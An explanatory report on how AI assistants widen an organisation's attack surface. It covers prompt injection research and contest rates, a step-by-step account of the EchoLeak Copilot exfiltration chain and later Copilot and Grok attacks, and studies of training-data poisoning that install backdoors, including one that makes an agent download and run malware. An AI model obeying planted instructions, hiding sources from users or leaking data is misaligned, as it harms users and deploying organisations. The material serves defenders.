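# How deploying AI enlarges an organisation's attack surface, and who is responsible for securing it

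## Attack surface, prompt injection, data poisoning and misuse

The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an attack surface as the set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. An organisation's attack surface is the sum of these points across all its systems. The idea is older than AI, and it includes points such as login pages and forgotten test accounts.

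An organisation that adopts an AI tool gives attackers more targets. If a company connects an assistant to its mailboxes, anyone who can email the company can put text in front of a program that searches files and writes messages. Attackers can also target the data from which the assistant's model learned, the accounts the assistant can use and the companies that run the model. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) describes the exposure at each stage of such a system's life in terms of who has access, what they can reach and how. These change from stage to stage. For example, a person paid to rank a model's answers during training can corrupt the rankings, while a stranger on the internet can only publish a page that someone's software might collect.

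### The companies behind one assistant

Few organisations build all of this themselves. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, observe that different organisations often collect the data, train the model, deploy it and develop the application. (The March 2025 edition was still the current one in December 2026.) Four parties matter for the division of responsibility:

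- The **model provider** trains a model and offers it for use.
- The **application vendor** builds a product on a model, such as an email assistant or a coding tool.
- The **inference provider** runs models on its own servers and answers requests sent to them. It need not have trained any of them.
- The **buyer** acquires the system and puts it to use. The law often calls this party the deployer.

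One company can hold several of these roles, and each company in the chain adds its own points of attack. An inference provider has to process a customer's text to answer it, so a break-in at the provider can expose that text even if the customer's network is secure. The customer is unlikely to notice such a break-in. One of the few ways to detect one is to plant a canary token, a fake secret whose use shows that an intruder has read the place that held it. Suppliers and customers can also write down who secures which part, in what the industry calls a shared responsibility model.

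### Instructions and data in one stream

The oldest comparison for the failure inside these systems is SQL injection, a nearly thirty-year-old attack on databases. A website takes what a visitor types into a form and inserts it into a database command. If the visitor types a fragment of a command, the database may run it. Programmers can prevent this completely with a parameterised query, which sends the command and the visitor's input separately so that the database engine never interprets the input as a command.

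*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why a language model has no built-in separation between instructions and data. The application joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and any documents it has fetched into a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model repeatedly predicts the next token from everything before it. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model may do so.

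In a prompt injection attack, someone with no right to instruct a model puts instructions in text the model is given to process, and the model follows them.

Vassilev and colleagues agree with David C that prompt injection arises because instructions and data share one channel. They also liken it to SQL injection, though they warn that current defences do not give full protection. David C calls that comparison dangerous because an experienced web developer will conclude from it that somebody will eventually ship the equivalent of a parameterised query, and he thinks it quite possible that nobody will.

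Developers have tried to draw the boundary anyway by wrapping each stretch of text in tags that mark its source (the developer, the user, a tool such as a web browser) and training the model to give each source a different authority. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether the tags make a difference inside the model. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five tags and trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activity which tag surrounded a passage. Because the words never varied, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tag. They then applied it to a conversation about gardening in a model called gpt-oss-20b, focusing on the passages in which the model reasons to itself before answering. With the correct tags, the classifier gave those passages an average 85% probability of being the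 model's own reasoning. The average was 83% without any tags, and 85% when the whole conversation was wrapped in the user's tags, which marked even the model's reasoning as text from the user.

So the model relied on how the text sounded, which an attacker can choose. This example is one gardening conversation in one model, but Ye and colleagues found the same pattern in other models, and their measure of the confusion also predicted real failures. They ran 1,000 attempts to make an agent (an AI system that can take actions through tools as well as answer in text) leak data. The attempts succeeded 2% of the time when the measured confusion was lowest and 70% when it was highest.

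Later work gives little reason to expect a quick fix for prompt injection. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters and role labels as useful engineering, but not a hard security boundary. Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, quotes Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, calling prompt injection an "unresolved problem". More training on known attacks does not reliably help. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reported that some agents became easier to hijack after training on a larger collection of attacks, and warned that a large collection may contain the same attack many times.

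The best public figures on how often prompt injection works come from a public contest reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models of late 2025 in 41 staged tasks. In most tasks, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no hint of it. In total, 8,648 attempts succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

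Dziemian and colleagues call these rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, since the participants could read the conversation beforehand and knew which action to aim for. Real attackers usually know less. But successes in the contest kept rising as participants made more attempts, and a real attacker can send many emails. At 0.5%, two hundred attempts bring one success on average. The models have changed since, and the organisers have rerun the contest several times, up to August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

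David C concludes that designers should treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges can trick into acting for them. If the model will always be confusable, the remaining option is to limit what it can do. This follows the principle of least privilege, under which a person or program gets only the access its task needs.

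### Counting the paths

Prompt injection gets harder to defend against as an organisation connects an assistant to more sources and lets it take more actions. Suppose an assistant reads four sources that outsiders can write to (incoming email, shared documents, web pages and support tickets) and can take three actions (send an email, edit a file and change a customer record). An instruction planted in any of the sources might trigger any of the actions, so there are 4 × 3 = 12 possible attack paths. With *s* untrusted sources and *a* actions, there are *s* × *a* paths.

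The company then connects its chat service, where the assistant can read and post messages. There are now five sources and four actions, which give 5 × 4 = 20 paths. The chat connector alone has added eight, or *s* + *a* + 1, where *s* and *a* are the numbers of sources and actions before it was connected. Three of the new paths lead from chat messages to the old actions, four lead from the old sources to posting in chat, and one leads from chat back to chat. Someone who reviews the chat connector by itself will see only the chat-to-chat path.

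The count doesn't reflect that some paths are more dangerous than others. Changing customers' bank details through a planted instruction is fraud, which is more serious than the nuisance of a silly message posted the same way. David C suggests grading each path by the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the tool.

Limiting permissions closes some paths altogether. A connector often works through an OAuth token, a stored permission that lets one service act in a user's account on another without the password. The permission can be broad or narrow, and RK (2026), in *AI agents are exposing a security gap between the data they read*, notes that developers tend to grant broad access because it is the fastest way to get a demonstration working. If the company in the example limits the assistant to reading customer records, five of the twenty paths disappear. If it also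 requires a person to approve each outgoing email, that person checks five more, and the other ten stay open with nobody watching. The approver needs to see the email itself, because agents in the contest regularly took the harmful action and then gave the user an account that made their work look harmless.

David C takes a stricter rule from an online exchange between two developers. While a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. This would close every path in the example, since strangers aren't allowed to edit the company's files. It would also stop the assistant from correcting a customer's record based on the customer's email, which may be what the company bought it to do.

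RK argues that these risks would survive a switch to a better model because they lie in the connections around it. RK is right about the number of paths but understates the effect of the model. The contest found a seventeenfold difference between the most and least resistant models, so the choice of model has a large effect on how easily an attacker can use a given path. The count also misses paths with more than one step. An assistant that summarises a stranger's document and hands the summary to a second agent passes on the stranger's influence, and if the second agent can write to a live system, the stranger in effect can too.

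### Injection, poisoning and misuse compared

Prompt injection requires a running system, but data poisoning can start much earlier. Data poisoning means planting false or malicious material in data that a model is trained on or later retrieves from. Vassilev and colleagues note that some publishers distribute a training set as a list of web addresses, so an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. Poisoning can make a model worse in general, or it can install a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Misuse means using a working model for a harmful purpose, such as breaking into other people's systems.

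| | Prompt injection | Data poisoning | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the attacker acts | While the system is in use, before it reads the planted text | Before or during training, or before the system looks something up | At any time, once the attacker has a model to use |
| What the attacker must control | Something the model will read, such as an email or a web page | Part of the training data, or of the documents the system consults | An account with a provider, or a copy of a model |
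| Whom it harms | Usually the user and the buyer of the system that reads the text | Anyone who relies on the model's output, including buyers far down the chain | The attacker's targets, who may use no AI at all |
| Who can repair it | The application vendor and the buyer, by limiting access and actions; the model provider can lower the success rate | Whoever trained the model, by cleaning the data and retraining; the buyer, for its own documents | The model provider, through safeguards and control of accounts; the targets can only secure their own systems |

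Injection and poisoning both work through data that the victim trusts. They differ mainly in timing, which affects how hard the damage is to repair. A company can delete a malicious email once it finds it, but may have no way to find the fault in a poisoned model it has bought. Further training may not remove the fault either. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors persisted through both fine-tuning (extra training for a particular task) and additional safety training. Retrieval (fetching documents when a question is asked and giving them to the model to answer from) and an assistant's stored memory fall between these cases. Material planted there stays until someone removes it, but the model itself is unharmed.

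Either technique can let an attacker misuse a buyer's own system. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of an email containing instructions for an assistant to send similar emails to everyone in the user's contacts.

An attacker can misuse a rented model without prompt injection or data poisoning, simply by opening an account. Strictly speaking, this adds nothing to the target's attack surface, but it makes the existing entry points easier to try. The target has no contract with the model provider and no say in its safeguards, so the provider has most of the power to prevent this kind of harm. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one approach, in which two products share the same underlying model. Fable has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users, while organisations with a beneficial purpose in those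 fields can apply for Mythos through a verification programme. No provider can restrict access this way if anyone can download the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and anyone with a copy can also train the refusals out of it.

The definitions above follow everyday usage, but the NIST taxonomy departs from it in several places. Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks partly by what the attacker controls, and they reserve "data poisoning" for training data. In their scheme, planting a false document in a company's knowledge base is an indirect prompt injection, even if the document contains no instruction. Their "prompt injection" is also broader than the everyday term because it includes a direct form, in which the system's own user tries to override the developer's instructions. Batzolis and colleagues go further and class prompt injectors as end users with legitimate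 credentials, which does not fit the job applicant with the doctored CV.

The gap is even wider for misuse. The taxonomy's category, "misuse enablement", covers only getting round technical restrictions that a system's owner has imposed. A criminal whose request meets no restriction therefore falls outside it, whatever he does with the answer.

The taxonomy also deliberately leaves out ordinary break-ins. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that AI systems inherit the weaknesses of other software, but they classify only attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning. A thief who steals an assistant's OAuth token and reads the mailbox directly has not attacked a model, so the taxonomy excludes the theft, even though the buyer took on that risk by connecting the assistant to the mailbox.

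## EchoLeak: an email that could extract data through Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is the assistant in Outlook, Word, Teams and Microsoft's other office software. When an employee asks a question, Copilot searches their mailbox, files and chats and passes the results to a language model, which writes the answer. Only people inside the organisation can use Copilot, but the mailboxes it searches also hold email from outsiders.

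In January 2025 researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, told Microsoft that a single email could make Copilot leak company data to the sender. They named the flaw EchoLeak, and it is listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711. It was a "zero-click" attack, meaning that the victim did not have to open the email or click on anything, but only had to keep using Copilot.

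*New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) described EchoLeak on 11 June 2025 as the first known zero-click attack on an AI agent. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) considered it less novel, because a dozen products had already leaked private data through links in a similar way. He blames what he calls the "lethal trifecta", all of which Copilot had: access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out. The attack also had to get past each of the safeguards Microsoft had placed around the model.

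### From the inbox to the attacker's server

*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) is the researchers' own account of the attack. The attacker first had to get Copilot to read the email, because Copilot fetches only material that seems relevant to the user's question. Ravia assumes that Copilot, like many such systems, represents each passage as a point in a mathematical space and fetches the passages nearest to the question. On that assumption, an email about one subject would be retrieved for only a few questions. Aim Labs therefore wrote a very long email that the system would cut into pieces. Each piece opened with a different office topic, such as onboarding or leave of absence, and repeated the same instructions. In tests, Copilot retrieved the email when asked about various topics. No safeguard applied at this point, since Copilot's search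 covered both outside email and internal documents.

The first real barrier was a classifier, a program Microsoft had trained to recognise prompt injections and block them before they reached the model. Aim Labs got past it by addressing the instructions to the human recipient and never mentioning AI or Copilot. Office workers receive requests to gather information every day, and this one was worded like any other. Ravia adds that good collections of real injections are scarce, which makes such a classifier hard to train.

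Once the email reached the model, the instructions in its text were for the "recipient" to take the most sensitive information available and add it to a web address. Ravia calls this a scope violation, meaning that text from outside the organisation directs the model to data from inside it without the user's consent. Copilot's permissions did not prevent this because they determined which files the employee could open, and the employee was allowed to open all of them.

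The attacker still needed a way to get the data out, since Copilot could not send email on its own. One way is to put the data in a web address. As soon as a browser requests the page, the server's owner can read the address in the server's log. Microsoft had anticipated this, and Copilot removed external links from its answers, but only those with the address directly beside the link's text. Markdown, the notation Copilot uses to format text, also allows the text to carry a label whose address appears further down, and Copilot did not remove links written that way.

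That was enough for an attack that needed one click. To remove the click, Aim Labs had Copilot produce an image instead of a link, because browsers load images automatically. The filter had the same gap for images, but the browser blocked the request under a content security policy, which lists the domains from which a web page may load material. The attacker's server was not on the list.

Many Microsoft domains were on the list, however, and some of them run services that will fetch other web addresses. The researchers first found such a service in SharePoint, but it worked only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. They found another in Teams that required no action by the victim. The browser requested an image from Teams, which the policy allowed. A Teams server then requested the attacker's address, which contained the secret, and the policy did not apply to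 requests made by Microsoft's servers.

Copilot normally lists the sources of an answer, so a strange email among them might have alerted the victim afterwards. But the email included an instruction never to refer to it, for compliance reasons, and Copilot left it out of the list. The victim would have seen a broken image at most.

Anything in the model's context could leak this way, including the earlier conversation and whatever documents Copilot had fetched.

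### The repair, and what customers could change

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study built from public sources, dates the first repairs to April 2025 and the full fix to May. Microsoft made the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The Hacker News (2025), in *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction*, gives the flaw's severity score as 9.3 out of 10 and reports no evidence of malicious use. According to Ravia, Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected. A customer would have struggled to check this independently, because the browser sent its request to a Microsoft domain that employees contact routinely.

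Less is publicly known about exactly what Microsoft changed. Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot now strips label-style links and embedded images from incoming external content. They also mention reports of new options to stop Copilot from using external communications in certain contexts.

Ravia says that, to the best of Aim Labs' knowledge, no administrator setting or user behaviour would have prevented the attack. Customers could still influence how much an attacker stood to gain, and a customer reviewing a similar assistant today would look at three things.

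- **The sources it reads.** If Copilot never combines outside email with internal files, the EchoLeak email has nothing to steal. The customer then loses help with any question that depends on a client's or supplier's email.
- **Labels on data.** Hermes Codex's *CVE-2025-32711*, an anonymous security guide, recommends putting sensitivity labels on important documents to keep Copilot from accessing them. Copilot cannot leak a document it cannot read, but someone has to label the documents correctly, and everything without a label remains exposed.
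- **Outgoing links.** The list of permitted image domains belonged to Microsoft's web page, so customers could not shorten it. A company could in theory have blocked the Teams domain on its own network, at the price of interfering with Teams.

Microsoft, as the application vendor, was therefore mainly responsible for preventing the attack. OpenAI, whose GPT-4 model Copilot used, could have made the model less likely to follow the email, but it did not control the link filter or the list of domains. The buyer could have helped mainly by limiting what Copilot could read.

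### The same weakness in 2026

After the gaps that EchoLeak used were closed, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (June 2026) described another attack chain in the enterprise version of Copilot, this time requiring one click. The victim clicked a link to a genuine Microsoft page, and part of the link's address went directly to Copilot as a request to search the victim's email. Copilot then put the result in an image address.

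Microsoft's safeguard against images in answers converted the finished answer to plain text. But the browser displayed the answer while Copilot was still writing it, and requested the image before the conversion. The request went through Bing, another approved Microsoft domain, which has a service that fetches the addresses it is given. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and has since fixed it.

Two more attacks appeared within days of each other in August. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) describes the first as an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, but the researchers who discovered the attack say it targets Copilot Personal, a separate product. United Nations University (2026) also states that the attack did not affect the enterprise assistant. The distinction matters to a company checking its exposure, although employees may have connected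 Copilot Personal to accounts that hold work data.

Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes an attack in which a link opened Copilot with a request already filled in, and an undocumented setting in the address made the request run at once. The researchers learned of the setting from Copilot's explanation of why such an attack was impossible. The request could make Copilot search the victim's connected Gmail account, put a password from an email into a web address and fetch that address. In a separate demonstration, a web page with hidden instructions altered Copilot's long-term memory when the user asked for a summary. The false memory stayed until the user deleted it, even after a password change. Varonis reported the flaws in December 2025, and Microsoft issued patches on 18 August 2026. Varonis knew of no real attacks.

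The second August attack, on xAI's assistant Grok, also began with a request to summarise a web page. Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026) describes a page containing encrypted instructions and the key to decrypt them. The encrypted instructions look like meaningless characters to a filter that only reads text, but Grok could run code and used it to decrypt them. The instructions were to assemble another "key" from the user's name, approximate location, subscription tier and prompts in the conversation, and then to open a web address containing that key.

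Adversa AI argues that Grok trusted the decrypted text because it came from Grok's own code rather than from a stranger's page. This is plausible, but the company did not publish a comparison with the same instructions in plain text or a success rate for Grok. The demonstration does show that the attack worked on the live product. *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* (Townsend, 2026) also covered the disclosure. Adversa AI had reported the problem to xAI on 3 June. xAI acknowledged the report but gave no date for a repair, and it did not answer two further messages in August. The attack still worked on 19 August.

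The closest successor to EchoLeak came from the same research team, by then part of Cato Networks. Simonovich's *ReLeak* (2026) announced three new zero-click chains in Microsoft 365 Copilot on 3 December 2026. As in EchoLeak, the attacker sent an email that Copilot retrieved while answering an ordinary question. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) lists three ways the data could leave: through an image address, a link in a saved file, or code that Copilot ran in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to block outgoing traffic. The image route again passed through Bing, according to Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026).

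Microsoft fixed the three chains between 17 September and 15 November. They were researchers' demonstrations, and Cato knows of no affected customers, although the headline of Fadilpašić (2026), in *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*, uses the word "campaign". Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, quotes the team as saying that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak.

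In the attacks that start with a link, unlike in EchoLeak, the attacker's text entered as if the user had typed it. Microsoft can largely prevent this by ordinary means, such as never running a request from a link until the user confirms it. ReLeak, the Grok attack and the memory attack on Copilot Personal share EchoLeak's weakness and have no such simple remedy, because the user has asked the assistant to read outside text.

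### How often attacks succeed now

These demonstrations show that an attack is possible, but not how often one would work. For current models in office tasks, the most direct measurements come from PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from November 2026. PromptArmor took professional tasks from GDPval, an existing benchmark, and added attacks modelled on ones its researchers had found. In one task, an agent must analyse a bond portfolio and recommend a trading strategy. The attacker's aims include stealing data, installing ransomware and changing systems without permission. Selected results follow, with 95% confidence intervals.

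| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Muse Wonder | 15.2% | ±5.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 31.4% | ±6.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 50.0% | ±7.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

The margins of error near the top overlap, so the exact order there means little, but the differences further down are too large to be chance. Grok improved greatly between versions 4.5 and 4.7, while Kimi K3.1 Pro did worse than Kimi K3, so a buyer cannot assume that an upgraded model will be more resistant.

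PromptArmor is a security company and gains business when buyers worry about these attacks. It also advertises the benchmark as having the highest success rates against leading models, which gives it a reason to favour attacks that work. The results could still be right, but they are a poor estimate of what a typical attacker would achieve. They also can't be compared with the contest figures of Dziemian and colleagues, where the rate against Claude Opus 4.5 was 0.5%, because the attacks, tasks and counting methods differ. Fable's 10% therefore isn't evidence that Claude models have become easier to hijack. A finished product may also be easier or harder to hijack than the model inside it, depending on the vendor's filters and what the vendor has connected.

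*When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (Stojan, 2026) summarises a July 2026 report by the security company Check Point. The company's detections of longer malicious injection texts rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, and by May they approached 1% of the prompts it observed. This suggests that attackers are trying the technique much more often, though part of the rise could come from better detection or a change in the customers Check Point monitors. A detected attempt may well have failed. The count also omits attempts that Check Point's tools did not recognise, and the EchoLeak email was written to evade detection.

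Check Point also found that the share of prompts with a high risk of exposing sensitive data doubled in a year, from 2% to 4%. That figure covers what employees type into AI tools and measures possible exposure rather than confirmed loss.

### Containing injection, or designing around it

Attackers have defeated many published defences by adapting to each one. This fits the view David C set out for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that organisations can contain prompt injection but may never eliminate it.

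EchoLeak illustrates why a filter that examines only the words will let some attacks through or block some legitimate work. A sentence asking someone to collect confidential project files may be an attack or a manager's ordinary request, and the wording can be identical. Stricter filtering stops more attacks but also blocks more legitimate work. A language model may be unsuitable for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted*, an Ars Technica article, compares the usual guardrails to a barrier at a dangerous bend that engineers could have banked instead.

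Some designers think they can guard against such attacks by placing a boundary between untrusted text and private data outside the model. Adversa AI recommends one such design, in which a first model reads the untrusted text but has no tools, passwords or access to private data. It can return only structured data, such as a date or an order number. A second model, or ordinary software, has access to tools and private data but never sees the original text. Even if an attacker completely fools the first model, it has no secrets to reveal and no way to send them.

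This would have stopped EchoLeak at the second step. The model reading the email would have had no access to confidential files, and the model with the files would never have received the instruction to put them in a web address. Reddy and Gujral propose a looser version, in which each answer draws on sources of a single level of trust and uses outside material only when the user asks for it. They write that EchoLeak would then fail by design, but their table of defences marks this one as failing to stop the final theft. They ran no experiments, so the table records expectations. The claim in the text is more convincing, provided that Copilot keeps outside email and internal files apart.

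The separation makes the assistant less useful. Suppose a supplier emails new delivery terms and an employee asks whether they conflict with the contract. To answer well, one model must read the email and the contract together, which the separation forbids. The first model could extract the delivery date and pass it on, but a condition in the third paragraph may not fit any field its designers foresaw. If they add a free-text field, the attacker's sentences can pass through it. Even strictly defined fields can contain false information. If an email gives a false bank account number, the model will pass it on in the correct format, so payments still need an independent check.

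Asking the user's permission before anything leaves the system has fewer drawbacks, but its effectiveness depends on what the user sees. In EchoLeak, a message asking whether Copilot could load an image from Teams would have looked routine. Adversa AI therefore recommends showing the full address, including the data being sent, and blocking new destinations when nobody is there to approve them. Employees who see such messages many times a day may stop reading them.

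The separated designs are compatible with the NCSC's position, since they too assume that the model reading the email can be fooled. They also offer a firm guarantee about what happens next, for any task that fits a narrow form. Sorting invoices by date may fit. But Copilot's main attraction is that it answers questions from everything an employee can read, including email from strangers, and few of those questions fit.

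## The 250-document experiment: how little poisoned data a model needs

EchoLeak's malicious text sat in an email, but data poisoning can put an attacker's material into the model itself. Large models' size once seemed to offer some protection, because researchers assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Large models learn from so much text that planting even 0.1% would be impractical.

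In October 2025 a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that the share of training data that is poisoned hardly affects whether an attack works. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that 250 poisoned documents were enough to install a backdoor in models of four sizes, although the largest was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest.

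### Seventy-two models and one trigger

The experiment tested poisoning during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of web pages and other documents. Souly and colleagues trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (another name for weights). Each model received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of text. They trained three models for each combination of model size, amount of text and number of poisoned documents, 72 models in all.

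The backdoor was meant to make a model write gibberish whenever its input contained a trigger, the word SUDO in angle brackets. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred tokens picked at random from a vocabulary list. A model trained to predict such documents learns to produce gibberish after the trigger.

The team tested the attack by having each model continue 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and comparing the perplexity of the results. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, so gibberish scores high and fluent prose scores low. An increase of more than 50 meant noticeably worse text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size at the end of training, and the models still wrote normally without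 it.

The team also tested a second backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. They continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

### What a fixed number does to the attacker's costs

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. A model with *N* parameters was trained on 20*N* tokens, so the poisoned share was 420,000 / (20*N*), or 21,000 / *N*, which shrinks towards zero as the model grows. The last column shows how many documents of the same length an attacker would need to reach the older benchmark of 0.1%.

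| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 154,800 |

If success depended on the poisoned share of the training data, as previously assumed, an attacker would need 22 times as many poisoned documents for the largest model as for the smallest. With a fixed number, the attacker needs the same amount for both. For a training set of 10 trillion tokens, the old assumption implies about 6 million poisoned documents. A larger training set also draws on more websites, which gives an attacker more places to plant the 250 documents.

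Anthropic points out, however, that attackers struggle mainly to get their material into a training set, rather than to write it. An attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could simply make that page longer.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how hard it is to get poisoned text into training data by posting comments on other people's websites. The researchers took 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on, and found comment sections on 3.4%. They then replaced real comments in the saved copies with their own and ran the pages through a standard cleaning process. The planted comment survived conversion to plain text 71.9% of the time, and 5.5% of the converted pages passed the quality filters. Multiplying the three rates gives an estimate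 that about 0.13% of crawled pages could carry a planted comment into the training data.

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into a training set. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million and consider this feasible with automated commenting. Most of those pages have no comment section, so an attacker who skipped them would need to post only about 6,300 comments.

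The real cost may be higher for two reasons. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live sites, which may block automated comments in ways that a saved copy doesn't reveal. Their planted comments also averaged under 40 words, far shorter than the documents in the 250-document experiment, so 250 such comments might not be enough.

### Whether the backdoor survives later training

The poisoned models produced gibberish on command, which is only a nuisance, and the largest model in the experiment was small by commercial standards. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the result makes poisoning more plausible but does not prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data.

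The experiment also did not test a finished product. After pretraining, developers train a model further on examples of good answers and on human preferences, which might remove a backdoor. Souly and colleagues simulated this step on their language-switching models by teaching them to answer in English even when the question was in German. The backdoor almost vanished from the 6.9-billion-parameter model, and about 100 examples cut its success rate in GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%. But this training directly countered the planted behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted can't target it so precisely.

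A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous backdoor through a full training process. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then trained each model further, using only clean data, to act as an agent that carries out tasks by typing commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download a program from the attacker's server and run it when the trigger appeared.

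The trigger that worked best was an ordinary file path containing the word "anthropic". With it, the largest agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 51.9% for the middle-sized agent and 13.1% for the smallest. A user could set off this backdoor by asking for help with a file under such a path, so the attacker would not have to send anything. A rarer trigger, a string of unusual punctuation that an attacker would have to plant in something the agent reads, worked on 10.5% of prompts with the largest agent.

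Hu and colleagues also compared two ways of writing the poison. With the file-path trigger in the largest model, fake transcripts of an agent obeying the trigger achieved 3.2%, while documents that merely stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software change, achieved 92.7%. The prose documents are also harder for anyone filtering training data to recognise.

These results required far more poison than the 2025 experiment. Poisoning 0.1% of 100 billion tokens takes 100 million tokens, about 240 times as many as the original 250 documents contained. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 short documents totalling about 500,000 tokens, close to the original amount. The rare trigger worked on 1.4% of prompts in a single training run at that level, and they did not try the file-path trigger. So far, 250 documents have been enough to make a model produce gibberish, but a harmful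 command that survives later training seems to need more.

Graf and colleagues found instead that the effect of planted material faded. They biased models towards one brand over another, such as Boeing over Airbus, and measured the shift before and after training on clean instructions. About 40% of the effect survived in their smallest model, which had 65 million parameters, but less than 15% survived in the two largest, which had 709 million and 1.3 billion. Hu and colleagues, however, found that more of the effect survived in larger models.

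The difference may come from what each team planted. A brand preference can affect any answer about aircraft, so ordinary training has many chances to correct it. A rule tied to one trigger has no effect when the trigger is absent, so training on clean examples has nothing to correct. This is only a possible explanation, because the two experiments differ in many other ways, including model size.

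250 isn't a universal threshold either. In *Pick Your Poison* (2026), the success rate of poisoning during fine-tuning ranged from 3% to 80% with the same model, trigger and number of poisoned examples, depending on which examples the researchers picked. In most experiments, researchers pick the examples at random, so the results may understate what an attacker who chooses them carefully could achieve.

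### False medical claims, with no trigger at all

An attacker may simply want a model to be wrong about something. Alber, Yang and colleagues studied this kind of attack in a January 2025 paper in *Nature Medicine*. AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety site, summarises the paper in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025). According to TechSpot, the team used GPT-3.5 to write convincing medical misinformation and inserted it into copies of The Pile, a well-known public training set. They targeted 60 topics in general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, and trained models on the altered copies.

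The team measured the poison as a share of the data, first replacing 0.5% or 1% of the material on a field with misinformation, then lowering the amount until false text made up 0.001% of all training data. Even then, over 7% of the model's answers contained incorrect information. TechSpot doesn't give a clean model's error rate, so it's unclear how many of those errors came from the poison. NYU Langone, the hospital system where the team works, reports a significantly greater risk of medical harm at that level. It also writes that the team injected misinformation into GPT-4 and Llama 2, which doesn't fit the description of altered training sets. TechSpot mentions Llama 2 only in a cost estimate.

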